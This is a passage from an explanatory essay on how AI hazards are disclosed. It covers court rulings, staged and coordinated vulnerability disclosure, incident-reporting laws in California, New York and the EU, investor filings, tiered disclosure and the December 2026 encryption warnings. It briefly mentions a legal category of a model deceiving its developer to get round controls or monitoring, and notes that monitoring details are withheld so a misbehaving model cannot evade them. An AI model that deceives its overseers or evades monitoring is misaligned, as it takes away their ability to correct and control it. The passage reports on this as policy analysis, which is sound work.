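The California judge examined the government's reasons and found all three actions unlawful. According to a law firm's account on Mondaq, the government's claim that it had to act fast rested on the mistaken belief that Anthropic could alter its models after installing them. At a meeting in February, Hegseth had objected to Anthropic's limits without suggesting that Claude Gov was insecure. The statute also required a "potential adversary" of the United States, and Anthropic was not one. The judge concluded that the claimed danger was a pretext. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security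 'Blank Check'* summarises the finding as retaliation for public criticism, with no credible threat to justify it.

The D.C. Circuit had refused Anthropic's emergency request to suspend the designation, citing the deference judges owe to military decisions during an active conflict, in this case the war with Iran. It only declined to intervene while its own case continued, whereas the California judge ruled on the merits. When the Mondaq account appeared, the D.C. case was still pending and the government could still appeal the California ruling.

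Amodei's worries about surveillance and weapons were already public, and the government neither tried to hide them nor argued that Americans would panic if they heard them. The case is useful more narrowly, because the California judge could check whether Anthropic was able to modify an installed model without deciding anything about military strategy. Many official claims about AI hazards depend on facts of that kind. For example, an agency's claim that disclosure would help attackers depends on which other models can already do the same thing.

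As of early December 2026, no well-known ruling has depended on whether news of an AI hazard would alarm people. This is not very surprising, since most of the relevant records belong to private companies and California's SB 53 exempts employees' reports from the state's public records law. The first such ruling may well come from a request to a government body that tests AI models, or from a dispute over sealed documents in a lawsuit like Kim's.

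## Choosing who is told and how soon

Even when secrecy is justified, it usually covers only some of the details, for some people, for a limited time. The chief executive in the detector case could ring the manufacturer today, write to the safety agency tomorrow and warn the owners next week, giving each a different amount of detail. That would be staged disclosure. The hard part is deciding how long each audience should wait, because the people told last seldom know that information is being withheld from them.

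### Four audiences

Unlike a company, a regulator can stop sales, demand test results from other developers and issue a warning that people will take more seriously than a press release. If it learns of a hazard late, the developer and the manufacturer decide between them how serious the hazard is, and both have a commercial interest in the answer. But regulators can rarely fix the hazard themselves, and an agency with few AI specialists may need weeks to understand the report.

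The people who can repair the fault include the manufacturer, which can rewrite the detector's software, and the developer, which can train its model to refuse the attack and close the accounts of customers who attempt it. They also include other developers, whose models may have the same ability. All of them need the full method, and each day they wait probably adds a day to the ten weeks. There is seldom a good reason to delay telling them, unless they seem likely to suppress the report.

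The people exposed to the hazard cannot repair it, so the harm from a delayed warning depends on whether they could protect themselves in some other way. Detector owners could spend twenty dollars. A hospital that relies on a faulty model could go back to checking doses by hand. If no precaution exists, an early warning only worries the people exposed and may give attackers an idea.

The rest of the public has no detector to replace, but people can press legislators for better rules, and outside researchers may notice something the company missed. A delay of a few weeks does them little harm, but during a delay of several years they may vote for officials who kept the hazard secret and buy from the company that did the same.

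It is hard to tell the exposed people without telling everyone. A letter to three million households will reach journalists within the hour. Disclosing in stages therefore works best among small audiences, such as a regulator and a dozen companies. Once the owners of affected systems know about a hazard, only the method of exploiting it can still be withheld.

### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

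Computer security researchers have faced a similar problem for decades. Someone who finds a flaw in a popular program could publish it, which would help attackers as well as users, or report it privately to the program's maintainers, who might ignore it. The usual compromise is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately, gives the maintainers a set time to fix it, and publishes when the fix is ready or the time runs out. The private period keeps the details from attackers, and the deadline gives the maintainers a reason to hurry.

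AI companies now find so many flaws in other people's software that they need such policies themselves. When OpenAI adopted one in June 2025, it said it expected the practice to become necessary as AI systems grew more capable (*Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, 2025). Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, maintainers currently have 90 days before the company shares details of a flaw. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to share details after 30 days if the flaw is critical or of high severity and after 45 days otherwise, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for another 14 days. If maintainers do not reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to take the matter to an outside coordinator.

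Two of the policy's other rules are useful for thinking about AI hazards. When attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the target shrinks to seven days, because secrecy then mostly keeps defenders ignorant. The other rule sets a later date for the full technical details than for the warning. Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch is available before publishing them, because users take time to install it.

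The detector's manufacturer needs ten weeks, or 70 days, to make the repair. That fits within the 90-day deadline but exceeds the new deadline for a serious flaw by 26 days, even with the extension. Under the 2027 timetable, owners could therefore hear of the flaw nearly four weeks before the repair. This would be good for people with a twenty-dollar remedy but bad for users of a product with no substitute. Anthropic's policy might not apply to a detector from a shop, however, because it covers only open-source software and closed software that Anthropic has permission to test.

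A deadline also works only if the people doing the repairs can keep up. According to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), the company had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects by 2 November 2026 and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, about one in eight. Some of the reports were only days old, and patches take a long time to write. Still, many of these projects rely on a few volunteers, and a short deadline will not produce a patch if nobody is free to write one. Anthropic says it tries to agree on a pace with maintainers before it sends large numbers of reports.

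The dashboard also partly addresses the worry that a company will later lie about what it knew. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the details. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the flaw, but once the details are public, anyone can recompute the code and check that it matches the published one. A developer could do the same with a report on a dangerous capability, and a judge could later check that the report existed when the code appeared. The date beside each code is weaker evidence, because it comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the date of posting.

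### Hazards that have no patch

Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* proposes that AI developers tell each other about significant risks and the measures against them, as in coordinated vulnerability disclosure, and describes a pilot with other labs. This should work well for some hazards, such as a prompt that gets past the safeguards on several companies' models. Each company can block the prompt within days, and then someone can publish it.

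It works less well when the hazard is something the model has learned to do. A software flaw is usually a mistake in particular lines of code, which a programmer can correct and test. A model's abilities come from training that adjusts billions of numbers together, and no engineer can delete the few that let it attack a detector. The developer can train the model to refuse and can filter requests, but a user who rewords the request may still succeed. If people have already downloaded the model, the developer cannot update their copies. The developer may also want to keep the ability, because a model that can find the detector's flaw can also help the manufacturer fix it.

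The detector case therefore contains two hazards. The first is the flaw in the detector, which will have a patch in ten weeks and which coordinated disclosure handles well. The second is the model's general skill at attacking cheap household devices, which has no patch and no expected date for one. Publishing only after a repair would keep that skill secret forever, while publishing after 90 days would reveal a danger that nobody had reduced.

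For the general skill, it would make more sense to tie disclosure to what defenders and rival developers can do. The developer could first tell the makers of such devices, who can strengthen them, and then tell the public after a few months, or sooner if other models seem likely to have the same skill. Someone outside the company should have to approve any extension, since the developer will nearly always have a reason for one.

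A developer that discloses a risk before anyone can reduce it may also face lawsuits and bad publicity. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts, where participants suggested a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for those who disclose such a risk in good faith. The protection would need limits, or a company could release a dangerous model, then report the danger and claim immunity.

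### California's reporting rules

California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law that makes companies report some AI incidents. California's SB 53, whose whistleblower rules protect safety staff who report to officials, has applied since January 2026. Under the California Legislature's text, a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

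- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

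The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to the Office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office. A large frontier developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, can face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report.

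All but the last kind require that harm has already occurred. The engineer's discovery about the detector would not count, and neither would a test in which a model guided a novice through making a virus. The hospital model that switched off dosing alerts is a harder case. It harmed patients, but the law does not define "loss of control", and the developer could argue that a model that takes a bad shortcut is still under control.

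Officials learn of hazards that have not yet done harm, if at all, through developers' risk summaries. Large developers must send the Office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model. In published documents, they may redact whatever is necessary to protect their trade secrets and cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

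Incident reports and internal-use assessments are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out much the same sensitive material that developers may redact.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act copies most of this. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026), so in early December 2026 no developer yet had to report under it.

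The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's definition of an incident and its grounds for redaction almost word for word, but gives developers only 72 hours to report one. That period starts when a developer concludes that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company cannot gain time by delaying its conclusion. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

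Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act is broader in that it covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants or decide who gets credit, whether or not they use a frontier model. A serious incident can be a single death, serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

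The timetable for the duty to report serious incidents under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act has become complicated. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), published in September 2025, gave August 2026 as the start date. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then amended the Act in July 2026. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the rules on high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Article 73 is in a different chapter from those rules, so the duty to report may formally have begun in August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect until the rules that define them apply.

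The amendments also changed who receives some reports. When a company builds an AI system on its own general-purpose model, the EU's AI Office supervises the system and receives the incident reports, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Probably little effect before December 2027 |
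| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Urgent deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours | 10 days after a death, 2 days for critical infrastructure |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | National authorities or the AI Office |
| Summary of incidents | Yearly from January 2027 | Yearly from January 2028 | None that Article 73 requires for the public |

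### Secrecy without a claim of panic

Under all three laws, officials learn far more than anyone else. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the governor had requested, named "public-facing information sharing" as a key way to increase transparency. The findings at the start of SB 53 likewise call for giving both the government and the public timely and accurate information. But if an incident happens in January 2027, just after the first yearly report, the public may not read about it until January 2028, and then without the name of the company or the model.

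None of the laws mentions public alarm as a reason for this. The California Legislature had to justify the exemption under the state constitution, and it said the reports may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". New York's redaction grounds are the same as California's. The EU's general confidentiality rule, Article 78, protects things such as trade secrets, inspections, security and legal proceedings.

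An official who feared panic might argue that it falls under "public safety". Under the British approach, predicting that people would be upset would not be enough. But the question may never arise in California or New York, because the exemption covers every incident report, whatever it contains. A Californian official who is worried about headlines can refuse a request without giving a reason that a regulator can test, which a British council must do if it wants to withhold a flood report.

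A reasonable argument for a blanket exemption is that companies will probably write franker reports if journalists cannot read them, and officials can do more good with a frank report than the public can with an evasive one. Jackson and colleagues describe a precedent in aviation, where NASA runs a reporting system that grew out of companies' reluctance to share data directly with regulators. The argument for frankness supports keeping the reports confidential, but it gives officials no reason to keep quiet about a danger that people could avoid. Though neither American law appears to forbid officials to issue their own warning, neither requires them to, so whether the public is warned depends on the judgement of whoever reads the report.

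### What companies tell investors

American securities law makes companies tell the public about some AI risks. A company whose shares trade in the United States must describe its material risks in public filings, and it can be liable for misstatements. But a risk is material only if a reasonable investor would consider it important, and investors may not care much about harm to other people.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of that harm appears in the filings. The study used 9,001 AI incidents, recorded between January 2016 and September 2026, from three public databases, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or used the systems involved. Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model, sorted the incidents and the relevant passages of the filings into the same 24 types of risk. Its labels agreed closely with a human's on samples of 100 incidents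 and 100 passages.

For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had made suitable filings both before and after the incident. The researchers checked whether the company had mentioned that type of risk beforehand and whether it did so in its next filing.

| Did the company disclose that type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both before and after | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
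| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The gap was also large within Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, so it does not simply reflect which companies had which incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because a failing product costs its maker money, whereas no particular person can sue over damage to public debate. They did not measure costs, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

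Companies have become more open. The share of incidents involving a type of risk they never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But most of their disclosures are very general. If a listed developer had told investors that criminals might use its models for cyberattacks, the researchers' method would count an attack on the detectors as disclosed, even though no owner would have learned from it to buy a second detector. The companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, and only 23 incidents led a company to revise its description of the risk to mention what had happened.

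These figures show that people who relied on companies' own filings would have missed most of what the press reported. They cannot show how many AI hazards remain secret. The databases depend heavily on press coverage, so most of these incidents were already public, and a hazard that has not yet hurt anyone does not count as an incident. The figures also leave out private companies, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

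It is uncertain whether better filings would make anyone safer. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries in American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. But the AI improvements they describe mostly followed pressure from regulators, courts or journalists. Meta, for example, shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement.

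### Proposals for tiered disclosure

Several researchers want the public to get a summary and a smaller group to get the detail. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) apply this to the models that developers use for their own research, some of which outsiders may not know exist. They propose that developers report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of these models changes significantly. The reports would cover what the models can do, what staff use them for, what safeguards exist and who oversees them.

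Most of the proposal concerns which details belong in which tier. The public might learn that a company monitors its internal models for signs of deception. Only a regulator or an independent evaluator would learn how the monitoring works, because a thief or a misbehaving model could use those details to evade it. Some information would move between tiers over time. A developer could tell regulators immediately which models are variants of one another, then publish this after a short delay, when it is less useful to competitors.

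Workshop participants in the report by Jackson and colleagues favoured similar tiers for risk models, which estimate how an AI system might contribute to a disaster. They favoured sharing general findings widely and detailed attack scenarios only with trusted technical bodies.

Tiers are a sensible response to misuse risk, but developers can also use them to avoid embarrassment. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer with weak internal controls may be more open with an outside reviewer who promises confidentiality, because it has less to fear from the review. They also warn that pressure to publish could discourage companies from examining themselves closely. Both points are probably true, but a regulator that accepted them without limit would end up hiding bad practice because it was bad. The British rule that embarrassment does not count as a danger to safety would suit the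 public tier too. A developer could then remove details of how its monitoring system works, but could not conceal that it had no such system.

Outsiders also need a way to check that the summary is accurate. Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate its risks if nobody else can check. They cite one encouraging precedent, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the evaluation group METR access to its most capable internal models for a joint risk report.

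### The confidentiality terms in Project Glasswing

Telling only a small group can also leave out people who urgently need to know. In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so that they could secure their systems before attackers had anything similar. These partners signed agreements with Anthropic that restricted what they could tell outsiders.

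Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, objected in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive. He argued that a large hospital or utility that learns of a flaw from Mythos, for example, should be able to warn smaller organisations that run similar software, with suitable vetting (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*, 2026). American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* made the same point about finance. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners, and community banks that shared some of its software depended on it or another partner to pass on what Mythos had found.

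Anthropic relented in May and began telling partners that they could generally share findings at their own discretion. It confirmed the change publicly on 18 May, as Babu (2026) reported in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*. Partners may now inform other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public, as long as they follow responsible disclosure norms.

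Gottheimer and American Banker still call the old terms a non-disclosure agreement, while Anthropic says there was "never a specific Glasswing NDA" and that partners themselves had asked for confidentiality because they feared becoming targets. Both accounts could be accurate. A bank has an excellent reason to hide a flaw in its own payment system, but a much weaker reason to hide one in software that many other banks also run. Better terms would have separated those cases from the start. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* adds that Anthropic had originally said it would share the findings itself, so it had not planned to keep outsiders uninformed. But every warning then had to wait for Anthropic, which could hardly know which small hospitals ran which software.

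The restriction lasted about five weeks, and neither Gottheimer nor American Banker identified an organisation that attackers had hit because a partner stayed silent. The risk was real, but it perhaps did little harm. Telling more organisations also creates a risk, since each new recipient may leak the details to an attacker. The new terms permit partners to speak but don't require it, so a community bank still depends on the goodwill of a much larger competitor.

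### The unpublished testing framework

The White House drew a similar complaint over a voluntary process for reviewing the security risks of leading AI models before their release. When officials met the companies to discuss it, the government was not publishing the framework, and only participants such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were to know the details. Aya Ibrahim, a senior fellow at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, objected that outsiders could not judge whether the tests were good. They also could not see the government's results or find out who had helped shape the framework.

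The government may have had good reasons to keep the test questions and detailed results secret. A company that knew the questions could train its model to pass the tests, and detailed results might show an attacker which model to use. But officials could still publish the list of dangers they test for, the names of everyone who helped write the rules, and what happens when a model fails. An attacker would gain almost nothing from that, and before a model went on sale, outside experts could point out dangers the tests had missed.

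## Wording the warning

An official can choose the right audience and the right day for a warning and still word it too vaguely to be useful. Suppose the owners of the carbon monoxide detector receive a letter about "a potential security issue affecting some connected devices." The letter is true and reaches all three million households, but owners can't learn from it that a stranger can silence the detector, that a safe one costs twenty dollars, or that the old one should stay on the wall.

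### What a usable warning contains

The owners need to know what officials have found out, what they haven't, who is in danger, what to do, and when they will hear more. A short notice can cover all of this:

> If you own a [brand] carbon monoxide detector, leave it where it is and buy a second one that runs on batteries and has no internet connection. These cost about twenty dollars. Someone can silence the [brand] detector over the internet while its light stays green. We know of no injuries, but we do not know whether anyone has already silenced a detector this way in a home. The manufacturer expects to have a repair in ten weeks. We will report on the repair's progress on 1 March, even if nothing has changed.

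The notice begins with the instruction to leave the detector in place because the warning could hurt households that take it down and don't replace it. Naming the brand lets owners of other brands stop reading. A vague notice about "connected devices" could lead people to unplug working detectors, much as confusing advice after Three Mile Island led families living far outside the official zone to leave.

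"We know of no injuries" is also more careful than "there is no evidence of injuries", which can mean either that someone looked and found none or that nobody looked. The difference matters here because a silenced detector with a green light might leave no trace. The date at the end commits the agency to speak again even if it has nothing new to report, which is when agencies are most tempted to stay quiet.

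The notice leaves out the method of attack because publishing it could help attackers. It also leaves out that an AI model found the flaw. Owners can protect themselves without knowing that, but the public needs to know it to question the developer, and a journalist who discovers it later will ask why the agency withheld it. The agency could publish it the same day in a longer statement, where it won't distract people from their detectors.

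The American researchers Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen reviewed studies of emergency warnings in 1990 and concluded that people respond better to warnings that are specific, consistent, accurate, clear and certain. They advised officials to sound certain even when the hazard was ambiguous. That seems right for instructions, because a tentative instruction doesn't help people decide what to do, but it is bad advice for statements of fact. An official can be firm about what to do while admitting that nobody knows how likely an attack is.

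### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Officials often worry that people will stop trusting them if they admit what they don't know. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, then at Cambridge, published five experiments testing this with a total of 5,780 participants, including one experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read a statistic on a topic such as unemployment or migration. Some saw only the number, while others also saw either a range around it or a sentence warning that the true figure might be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of figures.

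A message can increase trust in officials while making people less likely to do what they advise. In experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) found that openness about a covid vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but more trusting of the health authorities. John Kerr and colleagues (2022) gave British readers either a persuasive message about vaccines or nuclear power, or a balanced one that described risks, benefits and gaps in the evidence. Readers trusted the two vaccine messages about equally. They trusted the balanced message on nuclear power more, but those who read the persuasive one were more likely to support building new power stations. An official who wants people to act immediately may therefore do better with a confident message, but will lose trust later if it turns out to be wrong.

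Eleonore Batteux and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment with 328 British adults. Participants read either a confident or a hedged government announcement about a covid vaccine, then learned that the vaccine worked less well than expected. Opinions fell further among those who read the confident version.

These results should apply reasonably well to AI hazards, since they don't depend on anything peculiar to vaccines. Giving a range is the way to admit uncertainty that loses the least trust, but for many AI hazards nobody has an honest range to give. In the road-gritting experiment, people made better decisions when they were given the probability of frost, but nobody can give the probability that another laboratory's model will find the same attack by June. In that case the official has to describe the uncertainty in words and accept the slightly larger loss of trust, because a made-up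 range would be worse.

### California's rule on misleading statements

AI companies in California also have a legal reason to choose their words carefully. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they are following their own safety frameworks. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Large developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it.

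The rule applies equally to reassuring and alarming statements. A company would break it by announcing that its model cannot help anyone make a virus when its own tests show otherwise. It could also break it by claiming, without evidence and to impress investors, that its model could bring down the power grid. The exception covers only statements that are both sincere and reasonable, so an executive who believed the claim but never looked at the test results might not qualify.

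A developer that admits uncertainty is therefore safer. If the newest version of its model proves dangerous, the statement "We ran two tests and found nothing, but we have not tested the newest version" will usually still be reasonable, while "Our model is safe" may not be.

The rule has two large gaps. It covers only catastrophic risk as the law narrowly defines it, so ordinary consumer law would probably govern a false reassurance about the detector. It also covers only a developer's statements about its own models, so a developer that spreads a false rumour about a rival's model does not break it, and neither does a government agency that issues a misleading warning.

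### The encryption warnings of December 2026

In the last weeks of 2026, two AI companies and several governments had to warn people about a hazard they were unwilling to describe. It concerned encryption, the mathematics used to scramble messages, payments and passwords so that only someone with the right key can read them.

Encryption is secure only as long as certain mathematical problems take too long to solve. One widely used method, RSA, relies on how hard it is to find two large prime numbers from their product. Researchers have known since the 1990s that a big enough quantum computer could do this quickly, though nobody has yet built one. In 2024 the American standards agency NIST therefore published replacements called post-quantum standards. The main ones rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

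#### The rumour

CNN's *Inside the ‘horrible game of telephone’ that set off panic* describes how an Anthropic employee posted a 283-page draft on 15 November in the chat channel of a cryptography workshop at MIT and asked readers to share it only with close collaborators. The draft described a new quantum attack on lattice problems. As word spread, people claimed that Anthropic had broken RSA, which would have exposed bank accounts and private messages worldwide.

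On Friday 27 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that a "major breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis" was coming but would not endanger systems in use. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that on Sunday an Anthropic security engineer linked to the website of a new expert panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, and then had to explain that the post was not an announcement. Metz reports in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that Elon Musk also said he had heard "from a few people" that a leading laboratory had cracked RSA. Musk runs SpaceX, which owns a rival AI company, so SB 53's rule does not cover this kind of statement.

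Company boards demanded to know whether they were safe, and security teams had few facts to give them. Many teams were already exhausted. Less than two weeks earlier, firms had rushed to patch a critical flaw in the programming language Java and caused widespread outages, as Tangermann (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Preparing Announcement About Its Encryption Discovery*. Some experts told CNN that the lack of information had caused undue panic online and in boardrooms. Strictly speaking, it had not, since a board that questions its security team is checking a warning, as most people do. But the lack of information did waste a lot of time. Omni's *Efter krypteringspaniken* reports that Ciaran Martin, who used to head Britain's cybersecurity agency, blamed governments and AI companies for leaving the rumours unanswered and compared the affair to a circus.

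A quick denial would have been harder to write than the critics suggest. Anthropic later disclosed that its researchers had found other weaknesses "in recent months", and those did affect encryption in use. If it already knew of them that weekend, it could not honestly have told the public that today's encryption was fine. A company that denies every false rumour also reveals which rumours are true, because people notice when it declines to comment. But Anthropic could have prepared two sentences on what the draft was about and published them as soon as the draft left the company.

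#### Monday 30 November

On Monday evening Anthropic published four papers on lattices. One contained the new attack, and the other three raised its confidence in a different family of lattice systems. The attack is faster than older ones only for keys far larger than anybody uses. As an invented example, suppose one method takes *n*² steps and another takes a million times *n*. The second is faster only when *n* is above a million, and when *n* is 1,000 it is a thousand times slower. The real gap is far larger. The review group called the number of quantum operations "galactic" and estimated that breaking today's encryption this way would take a number of operations at least 302 digits long.

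The group also expected improvements to the attack but did not claim to know whether these could ever make it practical. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the group advised continuing the move to the post-quantum standards, choosing the highest security level that each application can support, and combining systems that rest on different mathematics. This was a good warning because it told readers what the experts knew, what they didn't know, and what to do. The headline of Otto (2026), *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, distinguished paying attention from worrying, though Sandman and Lanard would doubt that people pay attention without worrying a little.

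Anthropic said the results had no "practical, real-world consequences for today's security systems". That was accurate about the four papers, but many readers must have taken it to mean that Anthropic had found nothing that affected today's systems, which turned out within two days to be wrong. A company that reassures the public about one finding should say that the reassurance covers only that finding, at least if it has another it hasn't disclosed. Anthropic might not have been able to add that without starting a new rumour.

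By Tuesday the mood had calmed. Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* quotes a 1 December assessment by Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, that called the lattice research "purely theoretical." Woollacott (2026) reports in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to keep to their existing timetables.

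#### Wednesday 2 December

Two official American statements then appeared on the same day. The first came from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Office of the National Cyber Director, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. The three bodies disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use, and added that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography."

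The NSA issued the second warning alone. It described the same discoveries, "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing", as "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". It urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the accompanying guidance told those operators to find and remove several older methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies. The guidance did not describe these methods as broken, and the government does not currently approve any of them for such networks.

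Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a short appeal that evening for everyone to adopt the new standards "as soon as possible". Cloudflare also signed, but its chief executive, Matthew Prince, was much blunter in a post quoted in an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. He told people not to ignore or underestimate the news, and wrote, "Yes, it's a big deal. No, we can't give you all the details yet."

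Prince's post was candid in telling readers that someone had briefed Cloudflare and that they would not hear everything. But it came a day after Cloudflare had called Anthropic's research purely theoretical. The two remarks concerned different discoveries, and readers could not easily have known that.

#### How both statements can be true

Someone who copies an encrypted message today can keep it until a way to read it exists. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later", and the NSA warned that adversaries are already doing it. The mathematician Michele Mosca turned the problem into a simple rule. Let *x* be the number of years for which data must stay secret, *y* the number of years an organisation needs to switch to safer encryption, and *z* the number of years before an attacker can break the old kind. The organisation is in trouble if

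*x* + *y* > *z*

A hospital might have to keep each record secret for 20 years and need 4 years to replace its encryption. If attackers will be able to break the old encryption in 15 years, the hospital already has a serious problem, even though no attacker can read its records yet, because the secrecy period and the switch add up to 24 years. An attacker who copies a record today will be able to read it five years too early, and a record created on the last day before the switch will be readable nine years too early. A one-time bank login code needs to stay secret for only a few minutes, so with the same 4-year switch the total is about 4 years and the customer is safe.

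Suppose a mathematical discovery cuts *z* from 15 years to 10. Nothing changes for the bank customer, and nobody faces an immediate threat yet. But the hospital's shortfall grows by five years, and even switching tomorrow would not protect records already copied. In CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology described stolen data as being on "an even tighter clock than before".

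Similar reasoning applies to equipment. A device may check that its software updates are genuine with a method that nobody can replace once the device is in use. An attacker has nothing to copy and waits until forging an update becomes possible, so the device's working life takes the place of *x*. This is why the NSA worried about the equipment agencies were buying.

In IT Pro's *Confused by warnings?*, Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam said the two statements were "answering different questions", which seems correct. The three agencies addressed whether attackers can do widespread damage now, and the NSA addressed whether they might read long-lived secrets later. The denial of an "immediate and widespread" threat is also weaker than it sounds, because it doesn't rule out an immediate threat to a few systems or a widespread one that arrives in three years.

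#### Why readers were confused

The NSA had signed both statements, but neither explained how it fitted with the other. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile them. IT Pro wrote that the government saw no immediate threat but the NSA disagreed. The statements failed Mileti and Sorensen's standard of consistency, and the agencies could have avoided this by adding one sentence about stolen data to connect the two.

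The officials also did not say which discovery they meant. Anthropic had published its lattice papers two days earlier, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* linked the NSA's warning to that research, although the papers concerned the replacements for current encryption, not the encryption now in use. An engineer who believed that the new standards were the weak ones might sensibly have delayed adopting them, the opposite of what the NSA wanted.

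Readers looking for help in the joint statement first had to get through an introduction, which on the NSA's website begins with America's long leadership in technology and the fastest transformation since the Industrial Revolution. The statement also uses "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for all AI, which an ordinary reader could easily take to mean that something far beyond human ability had broken the internet. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* notes that the statement gave banks and other companies no timelines, no technical requirements and no details of the affected cryptography. Detailed instructions, such as upgrading the software that secures web connections and isolating systems that cannot be upgraded, were in a separate NSA advisory, which iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* describes as aimed at national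 security systems and defence contractors.

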